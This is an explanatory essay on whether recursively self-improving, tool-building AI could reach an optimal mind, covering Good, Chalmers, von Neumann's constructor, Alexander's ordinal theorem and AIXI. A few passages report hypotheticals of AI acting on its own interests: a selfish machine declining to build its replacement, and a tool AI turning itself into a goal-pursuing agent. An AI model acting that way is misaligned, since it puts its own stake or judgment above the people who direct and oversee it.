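# Whether an AI that builds tools could design an optimal mind

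## The claim and what it assumes

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. People and chess programs are agents in this sense. A tool-building AI is an AI agent that can design and make tools, including programs and other AI systems. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and philosophers have asked whether such an agent could design an AI system that thinks better than it does, and whether the new system could then do the same. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process in which each improved system helps make the next improvement.

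Some people infer from this possibility that a tool-building AI could eventually design minds with the best possible cognitive abilities. Call the system that does the designing the builder, and the system it designs the successor (which may be a rewritten version of the builder). The inference then has three steps:

1. An agent that builds tools can build an agent more capable than itself.
2. If every successor becomes a builder in its turn, the sequence leads to minds with optimal abilities.
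3. No limit stops the sequence short of that.

The claim doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. The better-known "singularity hypothesis", as formulated in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. A sequence of successors could take millennia to reach an optimal mind, or could improve rapidly for a year and then stall, so evidence about pace doesn't settle where the process ends.

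### What Good argued

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would not need to invent anything else after that first machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

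Good had sketched a route to such a machine in a short 1962 piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one matching the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978.

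Good wrote of "even better" machines, but step 2 requires a best possible one. Even if each machine in the sequence does outdo the one before, the sequence might improve without limit, in which case there is no best machine. It might improve by smaller and smaller amounts and level off far below what some quite different design would have achieved. Or it might reach the best possible machine. Good's premises don't make this last outcome more likely than the others, and he did not claim that they do. All he wrote about the later machines was that he could not guess what principles their designers would devise.

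### Better, best available, best possible

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses bakers to illustrate the ways of being better. One baker can beat another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The example can be extended to builders and successors if the baker trains apprentices.

An apprentice is *better* if she surpasses the baker who trained her. The *best available* apprentice is the best that this baker could find and train, given the young people in town, the baker's skill as a teacher and the years left before retirement. The *best possible* apprentice is the best that any teacher could produce. Many bakers have trained an apprentice who surpassed them, but it would be odd to infer that any of them had trained the best possible baker, or could have done so by carrying on for longer.

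A claim about optimal minds has no meaning without a *standard of optimality*: a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a statement of the resources a mind may use. Changing any of these may change the ranking. In a baking contest, for example, an apprentice who wins on speed may lose on taste. If the contest is to bake as many cakes as possible, with no cap on ovens or hours, there is no best baker, because another oven always allows more cakes. There is a best baker if everyone is limited to one oven and one afternoon.

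### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as explicit premises, so that an opponent has to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to use it.

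Chalmers argues for the first premise on two grounds. The brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. His case for the second premise depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly also stops producing more intelligence past a certain point. Learning algorithms and artificial evolution are probably extendible, and Chalmers expects one of these to be available if AI is possible.

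The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Suppose a system AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator AI₀. If AI₁ can design a system that exceeds it by a similar margin, and that system can do the same, then enough repetitions lead to AI++. This induction assumes that a gain in intelligence always yields at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*.

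Let G(x) be a system's score on some capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x could create. The capacity is self-amplifying, starting from us, if G′(us) is greater than G(us) and if, among the systems that descend from us, raising G by some factor always raises G′ by at least that factor. Let δ be the ratio of the first successor's score to ours. Then the system after n generations can score at least δⁿ times as high as we do. If δ = 1.1, a gain of ten per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

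Chalmers lists several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a ten per cent gain in one generation leads to a gain of five per cent in the next, then two and a half, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising in that series, but never by more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles, but he doubts that they would limit progress early on. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small on any cosmic scale, yet it was enough to let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Turing also had colleagues and a century of mathematics to draw on, so the comparison probably overstates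 the effect of raw ability. Economists' growth models treat the same worry more formally.

Whether gains in intelligence count as "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Steady gains of ten per cent on the original measure become equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and each step is a smaller proportion of the growing total. Chalmers therefore has to restrict the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of what "far more intelligent" means.

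Even if everything in the argument is right, its conclusion is only AI++, which is "far better" but not "best". The proportionality thesis also conflicts with the idea of an optimal mind. A builder whose score is already within ten per cent of the best possible cannot make a successor that is ten per cent better, so either the thesis fails near the top or there is no best possible mind. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012), replying to Chalmers, reduces the third premise to an induction: for any n, given intelligence of degree n, expect degree n+1 eventually. A series of minds built on that pattern has no best member, just as the whole numbers have no largest.

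This doesn't undermine Chalmers's argument, which needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The claim that an AI could design an optimal mind needs more. There must be a best possible mind, gains must continue until it is reached, and there must be some reason to think the route leads to it and not to a lesser design. Chalmers remarks that the arguments give some reason to think intelligence might go to the limits of what is physically possible, but his formal premises don't establish this, and his discussion of dead ends counts against it. A builder that proceeds by small improvements can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. Chalmers replies that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are many ways around such a dead end, and that a designer can also leap to a promising region some distance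 off. But he allows that there may be regions that neither method can reach, and claims only that the two together should carry designers far past ordinary human capacities. If the best possible mind is in one of those regions, these methods will never produce it.

The claim refers to "optimal abilities" in the plural, so it also assumes that improving one ability improves the others. Chalmers points out that a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming, might grow without improving the capacities people care about, like making peace or solving scientific problems. He expects these capacities to be correlated enough to make an intelligence explosion interesting. Showing that an AI could design a mind that is best at everything would require a much stronger correlation, or a separate argument for each ability.

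### Reaching through tools

Bostrom, also a philosopher, probably gives the strongest reason to think that building tools is enough. In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, he separates a mind's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, what it can do through the things it builds. He describes three forms of superintelligence: one that does what a human mind does but much faster, one made up of many smaller intellects working together, and one that is smarter in quality, as humans are compared with elephants or dolphins. Their direct reaches differ, since the fast mind suits tasks with long sequences of steps, while the collective suits tasks that split into parts. A loose collective of ordinary minds, however large, may be unable to solve some problems because the solution doesn't break into pieces that anyone could check separately.

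The forms of superintelligence nevertheless have the same indirect reach, since each could in time develop the technology to create the others. A collective superintelligence, for example, could build another form to solve a problem it cannot solve itself. Bostrom adds that humans have the same indirect reach, assuming we can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

A builder's weaknesses need not show up in what it builds. A person who could never multiply two 100-digit numbers in her head can write a program that does it instantly. This removes an objection that would otherwise look decisive, that a mind can't produce thoughts beyond its own ability. The mind only has to be able to get the first successor running.

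Still, if several builders can all eventually make whatever the others can make, this shows only that their reach is equal, not how far it extends. The equality also holds only "over time", with no bound on how much. If a builder would need a trillion years of searching to find its best successor, that successor still counts as within its indirect reach, but few people would rely on it ever being built.

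### Ability, motive and the word "tool"

A builder may be able to make a better mind and decline to. Good saw this in 1962: a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger, so that it would gain from the work. (He also wondered, in a note, whether a brain beyond a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. He thought the small size of human heads had more acceptable explanations, such as the risk of toppling over, and put it at "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling of the kind he was discussing.)

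Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People may refuse to build the first systems or forbid others to build them, and the systems may see that creating successors is against their interests. These motives affect what will happen, but the inference at issue is about what a tool-building AI *could* do, so a builder's unwillingness is not evidence against it. Resources are harder to classify, as Chalmers notes, because a shortage of energy could count either as bad luck that stops a capable builder or as a sign that the builder never had the capacity. Stating in the standard which resources are permitted settles the question for each case.

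Some writers also distinguish tool AI, which answers a question or suggests a plan and then waits, from agent AI, which pursues goals. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that this distinction is unstable. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses the owner's resources, those resources include the tool itself. For many goals, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a system told to do one finite thing and stop would stop. The reply was that a system can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan may still produce an agent.

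Who is right matters a good deal for safety, but much less for what an AI could design. If a passive system produces a complete design for a better mind and engineers assemble it, that mind is exactly as capable as it would have been had the system assembled it unprompted. AI companies already have their models write much of their code at human request. But engineers who correct the design, choose between drafts or supply a missing idea are part of the builder, and a claim about what the AI can build alone should exclude their contributions.

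### Some terms, and four questions

Theories of optimal agents define optimality mathematically, in terms of environments, rewards and policies. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. A *reward* is a number that measures how well things are going. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does after any history of observations. Two machines that work entirely differently inside follow the same policy if they would always act alike. As a first approximation, the best mind for an environment is the one whose policy earns the most reward on average.

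A *computable function* is a rule from inputs to outputs that some program can carry out, finishing after a finite number of steps on every input. Multiplication is computable. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt, even though each program either halts or doesn't. Similarly, a mathematician may be able to define the best policy precisely even if no builder can write a program for it.

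A *prior probability* is the probability that an agent gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. Good, for example, did not believe in God but, as Gizmodo recounts, gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to start with priors over environments, and the best policy may depend on those priors.

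With those terms in hand, four questions apply to any example of a machine that makes minds, whether the example is a theorem, a board game or a laboratory's newest model:

1. Who or what is the builder, and how much of the work does it do itself?
2. What is the product: a copy, an improved program, a whole new agent, or a definition that nobody can run?
3. By what standard (tasks, scoring rule, permitted resources) does the product count as better, best available or best possible?
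4. What limit stops further improvement, if anything does: the builder's skill, the size and speed of the machine, mathematics, or physics?

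## Von Neumann's constructor and whether a machine can outdo its builder

People have long suspected that a product can't exceed whatever made it. Descartes wrote in his third *Meditation* (1641) that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Applied to machines, the idea is that a chess program contains only what its programmer put there, so it can't play better chess than the programmer. If that is right, no builder can make anything more capable than itself, and the inference to optimal minds fails at its first step.

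Some early writers on computers thought a machine might outdo its builder. According to Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", although the designer could then weaken its play. Two years later W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), gave a general reason why a machine might do this in the paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?"

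Ashby argued that a machine can outdo its builder if it has a source of random variation and a way to select among the results. The designer of a chess machine lets it vary its play at random and gives it a rule for keeping the variations that win. Most of the variations will be bad, but a few will be moves the designer would never have thought of. The designer has to recognise checkmate but doesn't have to know how to bring it about.

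Suppose the machine tries 1,024 random variants of its strategy and keeps the one that wins the most games. Picking one option out of 1,024 is equivalent to making ten yes-or-no choices, so a hundred such rounds make a thousand choices, which are determined by the results of the games rather than by the designer. The designer may deserve credit for setting up the selection, but the machine can still surpass the designer, just as a pupil can surpass a teacher who deserves credit for the pupil's success.

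Selection depends on the machine's opponents, so a program that has faced only weak ones gets good at beating weak ones. The method still works, and game programs that beat their makers are now common.

### A machine that builds machines

Ashby showed how a strategy could improve inside an existing machine. The mathematician John von Neumann had asked a more physical question, whether a machine can manufacture another machine more complicated than itself. In lectures from 1949, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he pointed out that two opposite answers both seem obvious. Organisms reproduce, and today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones, so it must be possible to produce something more complicated than oneself. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, an automaton (a machine that runs by itself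 according to fixed rules) that makes another seems to need a complete description of its product, plus rules for assembling it. On this view complication is "degenerative", and each generation should be simpler than the last.

To find out which answer is right, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts. In one version there were eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine identifies parts by testing them. For example, a muscle contracts when stimulated, and a girder doesn't transmit a signal. Von Neumann ignored fuel and energy. He warned against choosing parts as capable as whole organisms, because they already do what the theory has to explain, or parts as small as single atoms, because the theory would then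 have to deal with too much physics.

The machine has three units, which *From Idea to Reality* describes as a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. It also has a tape that carries a coded description of some machine. It works as follows:

1. The building unit, or constructor, reads the tape and assembles the machine that the tape describes.
2. The copying unit makes a second tape with the same marks, whatever they happen to describe.
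3. The control unit coordinates the other two, so that the new machine ends up with the new tape.

If the tape describes a clock, the machine builds a clock with a tape attached. If the tape describes the machine's own constructor, copier and controller, the machine reproduces itself by building a second set of all three with their own tape, and the offspring can reproduce in the same way.

The machine has to use the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions and builds everything except a tape, and the copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it. This allowed von Neumann to leave the tape out of its own description. If the tape had to describe itself, that description would have to contain another description, and so on without end. He also considered a machine shop that could survey any object, list its parts and make another one. A working machine is harder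 to survey than a tape, though, because it may change during the survey. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

Suppose the tape also describes a loom. The parent has no loom, but it builds a constructor, a copier, a controller and a loom, and gives the offspring a copy of the longer tape. The offspring has every working part that its parent had, plus a loom, and its own offspring will have one too. If we count working parts, the offspring is more complicated than the parent.

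A sceptic can fairly reply that the parent's tape already described the loom, but random errors in the tape can introduce designs that weren't there before. If an error changes the loom's description, the offspring gets a different loom and can still reproduce, so the change is inherited. An error in the constructor's description is more likely to leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Most altered looms will be worse, but selection can keep the occasional better one, as in Ashby's chess player.

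Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum number of parts can only make simpler machines, but that above it construction can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines built from a dozen or two simple kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. This minimum does not apply to reproduction alone. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that Christopher Langton later showed that a machine can reproduce itself without being able to build machines in general.

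*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls von Neumann's account of the floating machine very informal. He worked out a more rigorous version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, but left it unfinished when he died in 1957. His editor, Arthur Burks, found errors in the manuscript, judged them all correctable and completed the design. Pesavento credits James Thatcher with finishing further parts. There is therefore little doubt that such a machine is logically possible.

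I think this proves less about intelligence than it seems to, because the number of parts in a machine is a poor measure of its ability.

Von Neumann wanted "complication" to mean a machine's ability to do difficult and involved things, which adding a thousand bolts would not increase. He said that nobody yet knew how to define or measure complication in this sense. He also thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, or fast or slow, without specifying the surroundings in which it operates. Similarly, a claim about optimal minds needs a standard of optimality.

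The constructor also cannot create designs of its own. It would build the best possible mind if given a tape describing it, but someone or something would have to write that tape. Von Neumann showed that a machine can build another without a loss of complexity, which leaves open where better designs come from.

### Can a program contain more than its source?

On one measure of complexity, the old objection that a machine cannot build anything more complex than itself is nearly right. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of possible limits on self-improvement, Yampolskiy (2015) cites the argument that no program can output a program of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. If a builder works without outside input, its own program,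 give or take a few fixed instructions, is already a program that produces its successor.

The same reasoning applies to a sequence of successors. To recreate the millionth one, you need only the first program and the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits to write. Yampolskiy reports Matt Mahoney's result that complexity in such a sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of generations. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little knowledge could be gained in practice.

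That seems too pessimistic. A page of random digits has high algorithmic complexity but no abilities, while a short program that tries every possible line of play would be unbeatable at chess if it had enough time. Most of what mathematicians do is work out the consequences of what they already know, which adds almost nothing to algorithmic complexity. The limit also applies only to builders cut off from the world, since experiments, data and random variation all bring in new information.

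Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. Then the rewriting is part of how the original program solves the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. The argument is valid if "can solve" refers to Bostrom's indirect reach, but a system's direct reach, what it can do itself, may still grow with each rewrite.

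### Alexander's theorem

Alexander (2019) poses a more serious challenge in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proving that under certain assumptions a builder always ranks above its product in intelligence. His measure uses *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω, and there are always more.

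Computer programs can name some of these ordinals. A program names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal named by the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing names 0, and a program that prints only that program names 1. A program that runs forever, printing names for 0, 1, 2 and so on, names ω. Naming ever larger ordinals repeatedly takes new ideas, and Alexander conjectures that each new idea requires more intelligence than the one before. An agent's score is therefore the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a name. A program counts only if the agent knows that it names an ordinal.

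The agents are highly idealised. They know all the logical consequences of what they know, they know only truths, and some program could list everything they know. Alexander compares them to an intelligent system in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems.

In his terms, a builder "totally endorses" its successor if it knows the successor's code and also knows that whatever the successor claims to know is true. The theorem is that the builder's score is then strictly higher. Informally, the proof goes like this:

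1. Using the code, the builder finds a program, N, that prints every program the successor knows to be the name of an ordinal.
2. The builder knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that everything N prints really does name an ordinal.
3. By the naming rule, N names the smallest ordinal above all of these. That ordinal is the successor's score.
4. The builder now knows a name for the successor's score. Its own score has to exceed every ordinal it knows a name for, so it is higher.

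A child uses a similar trick when a friend lists the biggest numbers he knows and she answers with the biggest one plus one. The successor can't use the trick on itself because it would need to know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which William Reinhardt had already proved impossible for an idealised agent of this kind.

If each successor in a sequence totally endorses the next, their scores keep falling. A falling sequence of ordinals always stops, because every collection of ordinals has a smallest member and an endless descent wouldn't have one. Fractions, by contrast, can fall forever, as in 1, ½, ¼ and so on. No chain of total endorsements can therefore be endless, and this conclusion doesn't depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence. The chain may still be extremely long. Every ordinal below ω is a finite number, so if the first drop from ω lands on a trillion,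 up to a trillion more drops can follow.

Alexander also describes a master agent that forever designs better and better agents, all less intelligent than itself. Ordinal scores illustrate how this could happen, since 1, 2, 3 and so on rise forever without reaching ω. A builder could therefore keep improving its products without ever matching its own intelligence, let alone producing an optimal mind.

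The score leaves a lot out, as Alexander acknowledges when he compares it to an IQ test. It doesn't measure speed, perception or knowledge of the physical world. A successor could rank below its builder on ordinals and still be far better at designing bridges.

### Builders that test instead of proving

Alexander's case against an intelligence explosion depends on the assumption that real builders totally endorse what they build, which he thinks is natural. A system that designs another presumably knows the new system's code, and if it wants the new system to be intelligent, it will make sure that system doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. But a builder can want its successor to be truthful without knowing that it is.

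Companies that train neural networks have the weights and can run them, so in a literal sense they know the code. But they don't know that every mathematical statement a network will ever make is true, and current systems make some that are plainly false, so step 2 of the proof fails.

The theorem doesn't rule out even a perfectly truthful successor that outranks its builder. Suppose a builder finds a program that it believes, but can't prove, names an ordinal above the builder's own score. It could write a successor that accepts this belief as an axiom. If the belief is true, the successor outranks its builder and may be entirely truthful, but if it is false, the successor believes a falsehood. A builder that wants to be outranked on this measure must either take some such risk or not know exactly what it is building. Alexander suggests that the latter could happen if two systems each wrote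 half of a third and kept their halves secret, so that neither knew all of the third system's code.

Builders that test their successors routinely take the risk. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) discusses two. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies the code of programming agents, keeps an archive of the variants and scores them on benchmarks, without needing proofs about its successors. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs and automated tests to evaluate them. Both resemble Ashby's variation and selection, except that a language model's suggestions are much better than random.

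Testing can also leave more than one rule standing, as Lu shows with a small example. A learner is trying to discover a hidden rule that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number. It knows that the rule adds some of the number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if the sum is odd. It asks about 3, 5 and 6, and a teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses the last two digits fits all three answers, but so does one that uses only the third digit from the end. The two rules give different answers for 1, so three successful tests haven't settled which is correct. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 would have settled it, but the learner can know that only because it knows what kind of rule to expect.

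Lu also ran experiments on when such a learner can safely stop consulting its teacher. In one setting, a learner that stopped once its predictions had stabilised had an error rate above 2 per cent in 193 of 600 trials. A stricter learner, which stopped only after passing 252 fresh tests without a mistake, never stopped with an error rate that high. However, it needed an average of about 1,033 answers per trial, while a learner that knew in advance which questions would determine the rule needed 12. These are toy problems, but they suggest that testing can give a builder good reason to trust a successor, though not the certainty that Alexander's theorem requires.

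### What rewriting can't add

Some limits apply whether a builder relies on tests or proofs. Lu considers agents that can rewrite everything about themselves, including the procedure they use to make improvements. Their tasks are yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as whether a number is prime. An agent may have outside help, such as a database or a teacher, or none at all. Lu proves that if this help stays fixed, no amount of effective self-revision lets the agent go beyond the tasks that some program with the same help could answer correctly for every number, given unlimited time and memory.

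The proof uses Turing's idea that one universal program can run any other. If an agent rewrites itself a thousand times and then answers, a single unchanging program could simulate the original agent and each rewrite in turn, and give the same answer. So if the whole process always ends with a correct answer, an unchanging program could already do the task. An agent with no outside help therefore can't rewrite itself into one that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. A finite set of training data doesn't change this, because the original program could have contained the same data.

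For any particular program, either a successor that prints "halts" or one that prints "doesn't halt" gives the right answer. But to choose the right successor every time, the agent would have to solve the halting problem.

Agents that are allowed to change their minds can do slightly better. An agent could answer "doesn't halt", run the program, and switch to "halts" if the program stops. It would change its answer at most once for each program and would eventually be right about all of them. In this sense, self-revision can reach answers outside the class. However, while the answer is still "doesn't halt", the agent has no general way to tell whether it is final.

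The logician Selmer Bringsjord has used a similar limit against Chalmers's first premise, that there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans. His argument assumes that human minds can compute things no Turing machine can. One model of such a mind is the infinite-time Turing machine, an imaginary device that completes infinitely many steps and then carries on. The argument also assumes that neither AI systems nor the process that creates them can exceed what a Turing machine can compute. If both assumptions hold, no sequence of AI systems, however long, will reach the human level.

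The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the first supposition, for which there is little evidence. Nobody has shown that people can reliably solve a problem that no computer could solve even in principle. Bringsjord's stated aim was to show that Chalmers's premise isn't certain, and a consistent possibility is enough for that. To show that the premise is false, he would need evidence that minds actually work this way.

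For most purposes, the limit on computable tasks leaves enormous room for improvement, because membership in the class doesn't depend on how long an answer takes. To sort a million records, a simple method might need about a trillion steps and a better one about 20 million. At a billion steps per second, the first takes around 17 minutes and the second a fiftieth of a second, yet both compute the same function. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a stored table, so that it can answer more and more questions quickly without leaving its class.

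Accuracy and knowledge can grow in the same way. An agent that gets 60 per cent of medical diagnoses right could build one that gets 95 per cent right, and both could be ordinary computable programs. A successor can also learn a billion new facts about chemistry, since any finite list of facts fits inside a program. Lu says explicitly that the theorem sets no upper limit on practical improvement and implies nothing about its rate.

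The limit matters more for the claim about *optimal* minds. Imagine an environment that picks a program at random, with every program having some chance of being picked, and awards the agent one point for correctly saying whether it halts. The best policy is to always give the right answer, but no builder can write a program that does this. Any program that always gives an answer is wrong in at least one case, and a program with that answer corrected would score slightly higher, so no builder could make an optimal mind by this standard.

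## AIXI, the best agent when computation is free

A best policy can exist even if no program carries it out, so we can define an optimal mind before asking whether anyone could build it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did this in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He called his agent AIXI, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains as a combination of "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi). AIXI is a mathematical definition of what to do after any history of observations, assuming unlimited computation. It is probably the most fully worked-out attempt to define the best possible mind.

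In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computation would let us play chess perfectly, but wouldn't tell us how to drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of the whole problem of AI.

### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Shane Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this with a coin game. In each round a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward.

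If the player knew everything about the coins, the best policy would be to make the guess with the highest expected reward. With fair coins, that guess is "one head", which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. It is harder to define the best policy for an agent that doesn't know what environment it is in.

AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones if a program can compute their probabilities. Legg and Hutter think this is the largest reasonable class. A larger one would include environments with no finite description, most of which have little structure for an agent to learn.

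There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same prior probability. AIXI gives more weight to simple ones, as measured by algorithmic complexity (also called *Kolmogorov complexity*). If the shortest program for an environment μ is K(μ) bits long, the environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that needs 20 bits gets a weight of about one in a million, and one that needs 10 bits gets about a thousand times more. Program lengths depend on the programming language, called the *reference machine* in this theory.

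The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Both answers are consistent with the data, but people reject 58 because the formula is much more complicated than "add two".

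AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what happened. Suppose the coin game has only two possible environments, one where both coins are fair and one where both have two heads. Suppose also that the two-headed environment needs a program two bits longer, so it starts with a quarter of the fair environment's weight. If both coins land heads, the weights become equal, because the fair environment assigned this a probability of 1/4 and the two-headed environment a probability of 1. After five such tosses in a row, including the first, the two-headed environment has 256 times the weight of the fair one.

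AIXI then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by weight. After that first toss, a guess of "two" has a 0.625 probability of being right (½ × 1 + ½ × ¼) and a guess of "one" has a 0.25 probability (½ × ½), so AIXI guesses "two".

In most environments an action affects what happens later, so AIXI has to plan. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which resting at the bottom earns a sixteenth of what sliding down earns, and climbing earns nothing. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest forever, but looking two steps ahead is enough to make it climb. AIXI looks as far ahead as its lifetime allows and considers every possible sequence of actions and observations, including what it would learn along the way.

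### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a way to measure the intelligence of any agent at all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts that they surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they turned into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

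Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent scores high only if it does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complicated ones. Any ability that earns reward counts toward this score, whereas Alexander's ordinals measure only a kind of mathematical knowledge.

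IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays one complicated game very well and can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher, as does an agent that remembers more of its history or plans further ahead. Legg and Hutter take these rankings as a sign that the formula captures what people mean by general intelligence.

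Legg and Hutter's score multiplies an agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results. AIXI maximises exactly this sum, with the same weights, so no other policy can score higher. Legg and Hutter explain that the two match because they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that the score measures the right thing. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance on those with 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines its score. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because the weights on an infinite list of environments can add up to a finite total only if almost all of them are tiny. That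 doesn't settle whether the bias should favour simple environments.

### Why nobody can run it

Computing AIXI's weights requires the length of the shortest program for each environment, which no program can find in general. Some short candidates will run for a very long time without producing output, and ruling one out requires knowing that it will never produce any, which is the halting problem again. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes that both the prior and AIXI are incomputable, which is why researchers look for practical approximations.

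AIXI is harder to compute than the halting problem. A program that can revise its guesses will eventually settle on the right answer to whether another program halts, but Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can always settle on AIXI's choice in this way. They also showed that a program can do this for an agent whose expected reward is at most some small amount ε below AIXI's, because the program no longer has to decide between two actions whose values are almost identical.

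*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that ordinary programs can get as close to the top score as you like. If later rewards count for less and less, the rewards after some number of steps hardly matter. A program could store a table of AIXI's actions for every history up to that point and do anything afterwards. No program reaches the top score itself, and for every program there is another that scores slightly higher. By this standard, there is therefore no best mind among those that someone could in principle write down.

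These tables exist mathematically, but a builder would have to work out the entries. They would also be enormous. With ten possible percepts per cycle, a table for the first 20 actions would need more than 10¹⁹ entries.

Hutter's answer to the problem was AIXI*tl*, a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long that take at most *t* steps per cycle. As he first described it, AIXI*tl* runs all of these programs in every cycle and picks the best output. Each program estimates how much reward its plan will bring, but a bad program might give an absurdly high estimate. AIXI*tl* therefore counts a program only if it has found a proof, in a system of formal logic, that the program never overestimates its reward. Hutter (2003) claims that the result is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

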